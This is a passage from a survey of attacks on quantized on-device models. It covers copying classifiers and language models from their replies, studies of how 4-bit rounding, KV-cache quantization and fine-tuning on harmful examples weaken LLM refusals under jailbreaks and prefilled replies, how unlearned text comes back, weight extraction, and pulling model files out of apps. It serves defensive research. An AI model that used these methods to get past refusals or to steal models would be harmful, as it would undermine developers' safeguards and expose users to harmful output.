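Copying the model takes little time. Huckelberry and colleagues measured the query speed of three STMicroelectronics boards and calculated that the 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries needed for copying would take 3.4 hours on the slowest board and half an hour on the fastest, where the camera interface limits the rate to 30 images a second. For the L∞ Square Attack, they give 67.8 and 9.3 hours for a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 images. The Square Attack would need fewer queries than copying for fewer than 50 images, but it works only if the device outputs its probabilities. Once attackers have a copy, they can make any number of adversarial examples without querying the device again.

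An attacker who can feed images straight to the chip could hide a person more easily by sending a picture of an empty porch. The surrogate would be more useful for designing a physical object that fools a camera the attacker hasn't tampered with. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a sticker that hides a car from a parking monitor and a pattern on clothing that defeats person detection. They point out that such an object could work on every device with the same model, and that many of these devices are hard or impossible to update.

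Their experiments do not show that this would work. Each of their adversarial examples fits one image and can alter every pixel, while a sticker covers a small area and has to work from different angles and in different light. A universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes that fools a model on most images, is somewhat closer to a sticker. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* summarizes the Fraunhofer team's earlier work, which found that adversarial examples generally transferred poorly between networks of different precision but that universal perturbations might transfer better. That team also tested only digital images, not a printed pattern in front of a camera.

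## Quantized language models on phones and laptops

A language model on a phone or laptop replies with a whole text, which reveals more per query than a camera that reports only the winning class. An attacker may want to copy the model's abilities from these replies, or to get answers that the developer trained it to refuse.

### Copying a language model from its replies

*How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who asks a quantized model 100 to 1,000 questions and sees only the text of its replies. The target is Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights. The attacker trains a surrogate model with up to 4 billion weights to give the same replies. Ding and colleagues keep the number of questions low because they expect a device's speed and battery to limit it. However, at 20 tokens a second, a thousand replies of 200 tokens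 take less than three hours, so someone who owns the device could ask many more questions.

When attackers ask only a few questions, the choice of questions matters. Attackers who draw them at random from a large collection get many on popular subjects and may miss others. If one question in a thousand is about tax, 500 random questions miss the subject 61 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues propose CLIQ, a method that spreads the questions evenly across subjects. It first converts each question in the collection into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups similar questions into 100 clusters. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, then takes up to 1,000 questions from each cluster and generates ten new ones on the same theme.

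The researchers scored the surrogates with BERT-F1, which uses a language model's internal representations to match each word in one text with the most similar word in another, then averages the similarities. With 500 questions, surrogates trained on random questions scored 80.08 at 8 bits and 80.03 at 4 bits, while those trained on clustered questions scored 82.74 at 8 bits and 82.92 at 4 bits. Ding and colleagues conclude that quantization gives no effective protection against copying, and that the choice of questions matters more.

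### What the scores say about copying

The BERT-F1 scores in these tests must measure similarity to reference answers other than the target's own replies, because the target scored only about 84 and would have scored 100 against itself. They therefore do not measure how faithfully the surrogate copied the target. Before it had learned anything from the target, the surrogate scored 81.4, less than three points below it. If the tests were the same, 500 random questions lowered the surrogate's score slightly, and 500 clustered ones closed about half the gap. With 1,000 clustered questions, the surrogate scored 84.35, slightly more than the target.

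The advantage of clustered questions is also uncertain. For 1,000 random questions, the paper gives a score of 77.97 in one table and 83.75 in another, so the advantage is either 6.4 points or 0.6. Results also varied for a surrogate with 4 billion weights, which scored 82.6 on one dataset after 200 clustered questions, 78.7 after 800 and 83.0 after 1,000.

Ding and colleagues never tested the effect of the target's precision on its own. They trained one surrogate on a 16-bit target with random questions and another on a 4-bit target with clustered questions, so both the precision and the type of questions changed. The 8-bit and 4-bit scores in the 500-question test are for quantized surrogates, but an attacker has no need to quantize the surrogate. The paper also describes 4-bit models as consistently worse than 8-bit ones, although the 4-bit surrogate scored slightly higher with clustered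 questions.

The conclusion about quantization is probably still right. Rounding the target to 4 bits lowered its score only from 84.51 to 84.27, so its replies should be nearly as useful for training a surrogate. Ordinary quantization also made little difference to how well image classifiers could be copied. A direct test would put the same questions to the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a target, train identical surrogates on the two sets of replies, and count how often each surrogate agreed with its target on new tasks.

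Such tasks should have answers that a program can check, because similarity is a poor measure of stolen ability. A solution with one wrong digit can match the correct one almost word for word, and some of the surrogate's improvement may be in length and style. An attacker who only wants a capable small model could also train it on replies from Qwen3-30B, which CLIQ already uses to write the questions.

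### Refusing as a decision

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The first few tokens of a reply usually determine whether the model refuses. As with other decisions, rounding mostly changes the outcome when the choice is close, such as when the model would refuse a request with 52 per cent probability rather than 99.

Quantization can change a model's replies to individual harmful requests with little effect on how often it complies overall, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 8-bit versions, using a judge model to decide whether each reply complied with a harmful request. The verdicts for the two versions differed on 3 to 10 per cent of the requests, but the overall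 compliance rate changed by at most about one percentage point, which could be chance. A few examples of a quantized model answering a request that the original refused are therefore weak evidence that quantization has made it less safe.

### Losses that vary with model and method

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested four models in 66 quantized variants, made with four PTQ and two QAT methods. Both kinds of quantization could weaken safety, and no method was consistently best. The first version of the study, which covered fewer models and only PTQ, indicates the size of the losses.

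For that version, the researchers collected 1,067 questions that a model is likely to refuse on ethical grounds. They used Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, to label each reply as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of human experts 92 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of safe replies. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding them, which protects the most important ones, and QUIK leaves some weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM round several weights at once to an entry in a lookup table.

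| Version | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For comparison, a 16-bit version of Llama that other researchers had modified to stop refusing gave safe replies to 63.3 per cent of the questions. Some of the losses at 2 bits came from garbled text rather than harmful advice. When human experts rated the 2-bit QuIP# version of Llama, unsafe replies rose from 7.4 to 13.5 per cent and garbled ones from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent.

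Kharinaev and colleagues also used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The Llama version without refusals answered 73.9 per cent of the questions correctly, the same share as the original. A developer who checks a quantized model only with such a test could miss a complete loss of refusals.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but rounding probably caused only a small part of them. Before quantization, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights complied with harmful requests 0.3 per cent of the time. The next table shows the rates, in per cent, for three methods that train the model further while quantizing it, using either harmless examples or ten harmful ones.

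| Method | 8-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 85.3 |

Rounding errors are far smaller at 8 bits than at 4, yet the rates are almost the same. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit models should have stayed close to the original. The further training is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues point out that even slight additional training can weaken refusals at full precision. The harmful examples also show that a model's safety depends heavily on who supplies the training data during quantization.

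Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no further training, but they used a different test in which the model chose its words more randomly. Compliance rose from 29.8 per cent at 16 bits to 42.4 per cent at 4 bits. They conclude that AWQ does more harm than AQLM, which had 18.5 per cent compliance, but this does not follow because the two results come from different tests.

### Disagreement between newer studies

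In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes good answers. The study tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while the main measure of answer quality fell by at most about two points or rose. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on laptops, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models.

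The most extreme result came from a Llama model with 1 billion weights. After 4-bit rounding with GPTQ, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 68 points, but its quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding rarely improves a model that much, so something else may also have changed, such as the way the software presented the requests to the model.

Kaya's results for a larger model from the same family, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, contradict Kadadekar's. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ version complied with harmful requests about as often as the original, and the GPTQ version complied 5 points less often. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. They also tested different files, made with different software. They agree on Q4_K_M,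 which had no significant effect in either model that Kaya converted to it.

Very small tests cannot settle whether quantization weakens a model's guardrails. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues write that quantization effectively disables them, but their own measurements do not support this. They gave ten harmful prompts to each of six small models, which refused 47 of the 60 prompts in the full-precision runs and 48 at 4 bits. No model's count changed by more than one. One of the six was a 4-bit file in both runs, so it could not have shown an effect of quantization.

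Quantization can also weaken refusals when it leaves the weights unchanged. A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens as the model writes, and quantizing this cache saves memory in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts and found that refusals could collapse at low precision. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights lost 15 per cent of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 per cent. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

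### Why rounding can push refusals either way

Kaya offers an explanation for the disagreement. Quantizing Llama 3.2 to 4 bits reduced its compliance with jailbreaks from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights did not change significantly on these prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version produced harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 for the original. When people labelled the replies, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, did not change significantly in either test.

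Kaya tested whether these changes were just each model's reaction to any disturbance of its weights. The test used 16-bit versions with weight errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding, but shuffled or replaced with random noise. Averaged over six such versions, compliance rose by only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and fell by 1.1 for Llama. When Kaya kept the real rounding errors but reversed their signs, the estimated effects also reversed, although each reversed effect on its own could be due to chance. Doubling the errors roughly doubled the effects.

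The direction therefore depends on the errors that each conversion makes. The same is true of the two-weight classifier, whose boundary tilted from b = 0.577a to b = 0.5a at 4 bits. It would have tilted the other way, to b = 0.671a, if both rounding errors had had the opposite sign. Two versions of the same model quantized to the same number of bits contain different errors, so one can refuse more often than the original and the other less often.

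Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks but did not get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, though its refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed. Standard quality checks would probably miss the drop in compliance, because with errors half the normal size, Llama predicted text almost as well as before but already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks.

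Kaya's study leaves out models that their developers quantize during training, as Google does with Gemma 4 and Apple with its on-device models. It applies more directly to the many 4-bit copies that other people make from published models, often with a single command.

### Keeping or restoring refusals

Using 8 bits is the simplest precaution if the device has enough memory. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the rate of compliance significantly after correction for multiple tests. For 4-bit models, Huang and colleagues suggest keeping the parts that govern refusals at 16 bits, which requires identifying those parts. A ready-made recipe that stores some weights at 6 bits, but doesn't choose them for their role in refusals, did not remove the change in Qwen2.5.

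Other methods repair the model after rounding. Chen and colleagues use the original model's replies as examples of good behaviour and train the quantized model to prefer them. They adjust only the weights that matter most for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. They report that this restores safety to the original model's level. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le projects the quantized weights back onto directions associated with safe behaviour.

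A repaired model can stop refusing harmful requests again if someone trains it further, for instance on a company's documents. According to *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, this happens more easily to quantized models than to full-precision ones, because rounding first shifts the model and then distorts the path of the later training. The paper proposes correcting for the rounding error before this training and making a second correction afterwards.

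### Unlearned text that returns at 4 bits

Developers sometimes need a model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book or a person's private data. Training a new model without the material is expensive, so they use unlearning, a short round of additional training that makes the model less likely to reproduce the text while preserving its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo this. With unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization.

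Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small weight changes that unlearning makes. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, both values round to 2 with the 4-bit scale of 1/7, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits, the values round to 38 and 39, so the quantized weight still reflects the change.

But this explanation is incomplete, because small changes to many weights should survive rounding on average. If every weight in a layer grows by 0.01 and the rounding steps are 0.143 apart, about 7 per cent of the weights cross a rounding threshold and jump by a full step, so the average change is still 0.01.

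Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced much of the problem to earlier rounding in the unlearning software. Five of the seven public code collections they examined store the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, when running on a single graphics processor. Near 0.30, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.002 apart, so a typical unlearning step of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value, however often the software repeats it. Near 0.002, the values are 0.000015 apart, so the same step changes the weight.

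Unlearning with this software therefore changes mostly tiny weights. In the code that Zhang and colleagues used, 83 per cent of the weights never changed, and the rest were close to zero. Coarse 4-bit formats round most values in that range to zero or nearly zero, which erases the changes.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounded the weights during unlearning. It rounded up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, instead of always choosing the nearest value, so that tiny steps added up. They measured how closely a Llama 2 model's continuations of news articles it was meant to forget matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 4-bit quantization, the score was 30.2 for the model unlearned with ordinary rounding and 0.09 for the one unlearned with random rounding. Unlearning with random rounding had removed more than intended, which exaggerates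 the difference. When the researchers stopped the unlearning earlier, 4-bit quantization raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with random rounding.

How much of the text returns also depends on the 4-bit format. GPTQ brought back much of it when a whole row of weights shared one scale, but almost none when each group of 128 weights had its own. Smaller groups usually have smaller maximum weights and therefore finer steps, so fewer of the changes near zero disappear. A test of one 4-bit file is thus weak evidence about another made from the same model.

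Larger changes to the weights are another remedy, but they can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. Less of the text returned, but the results depended heavily on the settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) sets a minimum size for each change so that it survives rounding. In its tests of older methods, knowledge also returned at 4 bits, but the measure of recovery rose by only 0.06 to 0.07.

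Unlearning that works at full precision may not last after rounding. In *DurableUn* (2026), 4-bit rounding did the most damage to the method that had forgotten best at full precision, but hardly changed accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep. Some newer methods hold up better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised one measure of memory for news articles by 4.7 points to 5.8, and another by 9.4 points to 28.8. A 4-bit model that had never unlearned anything scored 46.4 and 54.3.

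## Recovering exact weights from queries

An imitation attack produces a surrogate that answers like the target but usually has different weights. Some attackers want the target's own weights, which would let them do anything someone with the model file can do, such as compute exact slopes for adversarial examples. Queries alone can reveal these weights, at least for small networks that use high-precision arithmetic. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because the attacker treats the weights like a cipher's secret key and works them out from chosen inputs and their outputs. Quantization hinders this attack more than it hinders imitation.

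### Creases in the output

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) attack ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off when its sum is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output has a constant slope. Plotted over two inputs, the output looks like a sheet of paper folded into flat pieces. Along each crease, one neuron's sum is exactly zero.

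Suppose that near the point a = 1, b = 1 the output of a network is

f(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.4b + 2 × max(0, 0.30a − 0.52b + 0.22)

where the last term comes from one neuron and the rest from neurons that do not switch nearby. The attacker knows none of these numbers and can only query f. To find the crease, they measure the slope at both ends of a line. If the slopes differ, there is a crease in between, and the attacker keeps halving the line until they have located it.

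The attacker then measures the slopes on either side of the crease. With respect to a, the slope is 0.1 where the neuron is off and 0.7 where it is on, a change of 0.6. With respect to b, it goes from 0.4 to −0.64, a change of −1.04. The other neurons contribute the same amount on both sides, so they cancel out. The ratio of the two changes, −1.04/0.6, equals the ratio of the neuron's weights, −0.52/0.30, so the attacker knows the weights up to a common factor. The neuron's sum must be zero at the crease, which gives the constant, 0.22, up to the same factor.

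The size of the factor does not matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and its constant while halving the weight of its output in the next layer leaves f unchanged. The sign matters because a neuron with the sum −0.30a + 0.52b − 0.22 would produce the same crease but be on where the real one is off. To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues nudge the neuron's sum up and down while holding the layer's other sums fixed, and see which nudge changes the output. This requires, among other conditions, that no layer be wider than the one before it. Otherwise, their method may have to try combinations of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster method in 2024.

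Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs and repeat the attack on the second. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker cannot set their inputs freely. At any input, about half the neurons in the previous layer are also off, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights that follow them and has to combine partial results from several creases. The largest network in the paper had 100,480 parameters (weights and constants) in a single hidden layer and an output layer. The attack took less than an hour, and the largest error in any parameter was about 0.0000000014.

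### Bends in the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only the winning class cannot measure the slopes of the model's outputs, but can still find the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the line segment between two inputs with different labels. The boundary is straight within each region where the network is linear and usually bends where it crosses into another, because a neuron switches on or off there. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, follow the boundary until it bends and measure its orientation on either side.

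A bend reveals less than a crease because the attacker learns the directions of the two slopes but not their sizes, and so cannot subtract one from the other. A single bend only narrows the neuron's weights to a plane of possible directions. A second bend from the same neuron gives another plane, and the weights lie along the line where the two planes meet. The attacker does not know which bends belong to the same neuron, so they have to compare a huge number of pairs.

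Carlini and colleagues report recovering a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The previous hard-label attack had handled at most four neurons. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the experiment did not rely on labels alone, because the step that finds the signs read the decision boundary's directions and the neurons' states from inside the model. Carlini and colleagues later added a test that used only labels, but they ran it on an artificial network with specially constructed weights.

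The running time also did not include comparing the bends, which Carlini and colleagues expected to take weeks. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that grouping 100,000 bends for the first layer alone would take about 94 years with the original method. Their faster method took 6.4 hours for that layer, although they too used the model's internal slopes to find the bends. In a separate test using only labels, they recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

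Ito and colleagues' attack, from September 2026, is the first to recover whole trained networks with several hidden layers from labels alone. Its main advance is a way to find the signs without further queries. A neuron's weights influence the direction of the boundary only on the side where the neuron is on. The attacker therefore compares the two sides over about 50 bends and picks the side where the direction depends more on those weights. For neurons that are always on and so never produce a crease, the team's earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), proposed reading the weights from the creases of the next layer.

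The targets were classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. When tested on random noise rather than pictures, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of inputs.

A copy's predictions can agree closely with the target's even when the attacker has not found the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) studied what they call assisted extraction, in which the attacker can also read slopes, activations and the true weights. When they withheld the true weights from the search for signs, it became less accurate, but the predictions still agreed closely with the target's. Even with assistance, their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56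 and 58 per cent of inputs.

### Why the attacks need precise numbers

The attacker calculates slopes from tiny differences between outputs. In the example, raising a by 0.000001 where the neuron is on raises f by 0.0000007. The steps must be this small because a larger one could cross other creases and mix the effects of several neurons. The attacker can measure such a small difference with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. But Carlini and colleagues found in 2020 that errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. They therefore had to refine each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

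A classifier that reports probabilities in steps of 1/256 will almost always give the same answer to two inputs this close together. If f were rounded this way, the attacker would have to raise a by about 0.0056 to change f by one step. Raising a by 0.1 would change f by about 18 steps, but rounding could still make the estimated slope wrong by 6 per cent. In a network with hundreds of neurons, such a large change would probably also cross several creases.

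Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, found that the 2020 attack failed completely when they rounded the outputs to steps of 2⁻³¹, about eight million times finer than steps of 1/256. This rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion. According to the paper, however, rounding is not a free defence, even though it defeats the original attack.

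Rounding inside the network is a separate obstacle that also affects hard-label attacks. Rounded activations turn both the output and the decision boundary into staircases. If a device rounds both inputs of the two-weight classifier to 8 bits, the boundary b = 0.577a breaks into horizontal and vertical pieces one or two steps long. An attacker who follows the boundary finds a corner wherever two pieces meet, but none of these corners marks a neuron.

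The boundary's overall direction is still visible over longer distances. Measuring its rise over 100 steps gives the slope to within about 0.01. But an accuracy of 0.0001 would require a straight stretch of about 10,000 steps, and an 8-bit input has only 255. An attacker might do better by changing many pixels at once and averaging the results, but none of these papers tests this on a quantized network.

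Neither obstacle arises when the developer quantizes only the weights and leaves the activations and outputs in floating point. The output still has sloping pieces and creases, so the attacker faces an ordinary floating-point network whose weights are limited to a fixed set of values. Many language models on phones are quantized this way, although their floating-point numbers often have only 16 bits.

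### Which number formats have fallen

16-bit arithmetic no longer looks like a barrier to query attacks in itself. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered close approximations at 16 bits of a single transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. They ran the block in four floating-point formats: FP64, FP32, FP16 and BF16 (bfloat16). In blocks with up to a million parameters, the copy's output differed from the target's by at most 0.11 per cent in FP16 and 0.82 per cent in BF16. By contrast, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, judge that query attacks do not apply to their 16-bit image classifiers, partly because these attacks typically need 64-bit numbers.

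Zheng and colleagues avoid tiny steps between inputs where rounding would hide their effect. For one of their two types of block, for example, they query widely spaced inputs and train an oversized network to reproduce the target's outputs. They then compute the required curvature from this network, at any precision they choose. Finally, they adjust all the recovered weights together until the copy's outputs match the target's. Fitting many outputs at once averages out much of the rounding error.

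This is the best evidence that a query attack might also work on an integer-quantized network. BF16 keeps only 8 significant bits, so it is about as coarse as an 8-bit integer for large values. It is much finer for small values, whereas an 8-bit integer format rounds everything below half a step to zero.

The experiment also favoured the attacker in several ways. The weights were random rather than trained, and the attacker could feed in any list of numbers instead of text. Each answer from the largest block contained 256 numbers, whereas a device that returns one label reveals far less information. Even so, the recovery was only approximate, and in the smallest BF16 block the recovered weights of the worst neuron were off by 9 per cent.

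None of these papers reports a query attack that recovers an integer-quantized network exactly. Zheng and colleagues also compare earlier attacks on parts of transformers, but their comparison includes only floating-point formats.

### Whether 256 possible values help

Quantization helps an attacker recover exact weights once they have good estimates, because an 8-bit weight has at most 256 possible values. Suppose they know a neuron's weights approximately, up to a common factor, and the developer chose the neuron's scale to fit its largest weight. The device then stores that weight as 127 or −127, so the attacker can work out the size of the factor. They can now round every other estimate to the nearest integer, and the result is exact if the error is less than half a step, or 0.4 per cent of the largest weight. With 4-bit weights, the error can be as large as 7 per cent.

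Rounding the estimates would also stop errors from growing across layers, because an exactly recovered first layer passes no error on to the second. Low precision could therefore make exact recovery easier when only the network's weights are quantized.

The small number of values is much less useful for finding the estimates in the first place, because the attacker cannot test one weight at a time. Every answer depends on all the weights together. A neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small digit image, has 255⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of 8-bit weights, a number with almost 1,900 digits. A filter with nine 4-bit weights has only 38 billion, few enough for a computer to try them all. But the attacker would have to see that filter's output separately, and queries show only the network's final answer. (Power traces come closer to showing single weights at work.)

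Rounding can also hide the difference between neighbouring weight values. In the integer scheme of Jacob and colleagues, the chip multiplies each sum by M before rounding it to 8 bits. Suppose M is 0.002 and an activation is 100 steps above its zero point. Raising the weight from 38 to 39 adds 100 to the sum but only 0.2 of a step to the scaled result, so the rounded result stays the same about four times out of five. If the difference never changes the final answer for any possible input, an attacker cannot tell from queries whether the stored weight is 38 or 39. Either value would serve an attacker who only wants a network that behaves identically.

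Quantization also reduces the information an attacker has to collect, but the amount of information needed is not what limits current attacks. Biswas and colleagues note that one label out of K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. Ito and colleagues' network with four hidden layers has 13,546 parameters. If all parameter values were equally likely, an attacker would need at least 130,000 labels to determine them at 32 bits each and 33,000 at 8 bits, but the actual attack used 5.3 billion.

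### From simulation to a device

Query-only attacks would take very different amounts of time on a real device. The table assumes 30 queries a second, the limit the camera interface set on the fastest microcontroller board that Huckelberry and colleagues tested.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Target | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact score | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | 3 million | 27 hours |
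| Chen and colleagues | Label | Two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 2.2 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Label | 13,546 parameters, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Label | 14,090 parameters, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 112 years |

The fastest of these attacks needs a 64-bit score, which a camera with one output pin does not provide. The attacks also require the attacker to know the network's structure and choose inputs with many decimal places. Someone who replaces the camera can send only whole pixel values from 0 to 255, which are too coarse to locate a bend precisely. None of the experiments in the table used a physical edge device or an integer-quantized network. By comparison, Huckelberry and colleagues' imitation attack on an 8-bit classifier needed 50,000 queries, or about half an hour on the same board.

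## Taking model files out of apps and browsers

People can copy the file of a model stored on their own phone or laptop, so they don't need billions of queries to recover its weights. The file contains the exact weights the device uses, along with the network's structure, which query attacks have to assume. The only obstacle is any protection the developer has added, and many apps have none.

### Finding the file

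An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can download and unpack. The model files inside often have a recognisable ending such as .tflite, but not always. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps by hand for *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention, so their search software also considered folder names, file sizes and whether the app included a machine-learning library. Another 109 apps had such a library but no model, so they must download one after installation.

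The software checked whether a model file was encrypted by measuring its entropy, which reflects how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values. Encrypted files come very close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while ordinary model files were typically between 3.5 and 7.5.

Ordinary encryption protects a model only until the app uses it, because the app has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. Researchers therefore run the app on their own phone, monitor it while it loads the model, and copy the memory that holds the decrypted version. They recognise the model by markers its file format always contains, or by a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file.

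### How many models are exposed

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device, of which 602 (41 per cent) did not encrypt them. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26 per cent of the machine-learning apps used it, compared with 66 per cent in the largest Chinese sample. Of the 6,522 model files they counted, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65 per cent, although the paper reports 77 per cent.

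They also report extracting models from 66 per cent of the protected apps by copying them from memory. This percentage probably covers only the apps they ran, because they report that the 18 distinct models they extracted affect 347 protected apps, or 43 per cent of the total. One model can affect many apps because developers often buy models for tasks such as face recognition from the same few suppliers. A single model for checking that a camera is looking at a live person was in 81 apps.

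In August 2024, Nayan, Guo and colleagues published a larger count in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. They searched about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which 3,000 were distinct. They could read 49 per cent of all the models, and 34 per cent of the distinct ones, straight from the packages. Theirs is the largest sample covered in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review of the field by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues. The review describes all 16,500 models as successfully extracted, but Nayan's team could read only about 8,000 of them straight from the packages.

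Copying models from memory worked much less well in the newer study. Nayan and colleagues found 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that Sun's extraction tool could handle, tried the tool on ten of them, and extracted no complete models. Some apps blocked monitoring, and others would not start the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but they suggest that encryption prevents large-scale copying even if it cannot stop someone who focuses on one app.

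A stolen file is also of little use to someone who does not know what inputs the model expects or what its outputs mean. DeMistify, a 2024 tool, gets around this by finding the app's own code for preparing the input and running the model, then writing scripts that call it. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 per cent) reusable. This figure measures how often an outsider can use a model, which does not always require reading its weights.

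### What a quantized file gives away

Quantization makes a stolen model easier to use, because the file is smaller and already runs on cheap hardware, but it does little to hide the weights. The device needs the scales (S) and zero points (Z) to run the model, so the file stores them with the integers. The formula r = S(q − Z) then converts each stored integer q back into a real number r.

The attacker gets only the rounded weight, which narrows the original to a range. With 8-bit weights and a scale of 1/127, a stored 38 could have been anything between 0.2953 and 0.3031. With 4-bit weights and a scale of 1/7, a stored 2 could have been anything between 0.2143 and 0.3571. This uncertainty protects the developer's full-precision original, which may be valuable if the developer wants to make other products from it. The product on the phone is still exposed because it runs on the rounded weights,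 and the thief has all of them. Formats that replace evenly spaced steps with a lookup table are no safer, since the device needs the table too.

Quantization is more of an obstacle when the app has no model file. Some developers use a compiler to turn the network into machine code, which scatters its structure and weights through an ordinary program. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt networks from such programs, using a language model to identify what each piece of code computed. It recovered the networks almost exactly from 88 programs without quantization. The networks it recovered from eight quantized programs were only functionally similar, with an average accuracy of 72 per cent for the top answer and 86 per cent for the top five.

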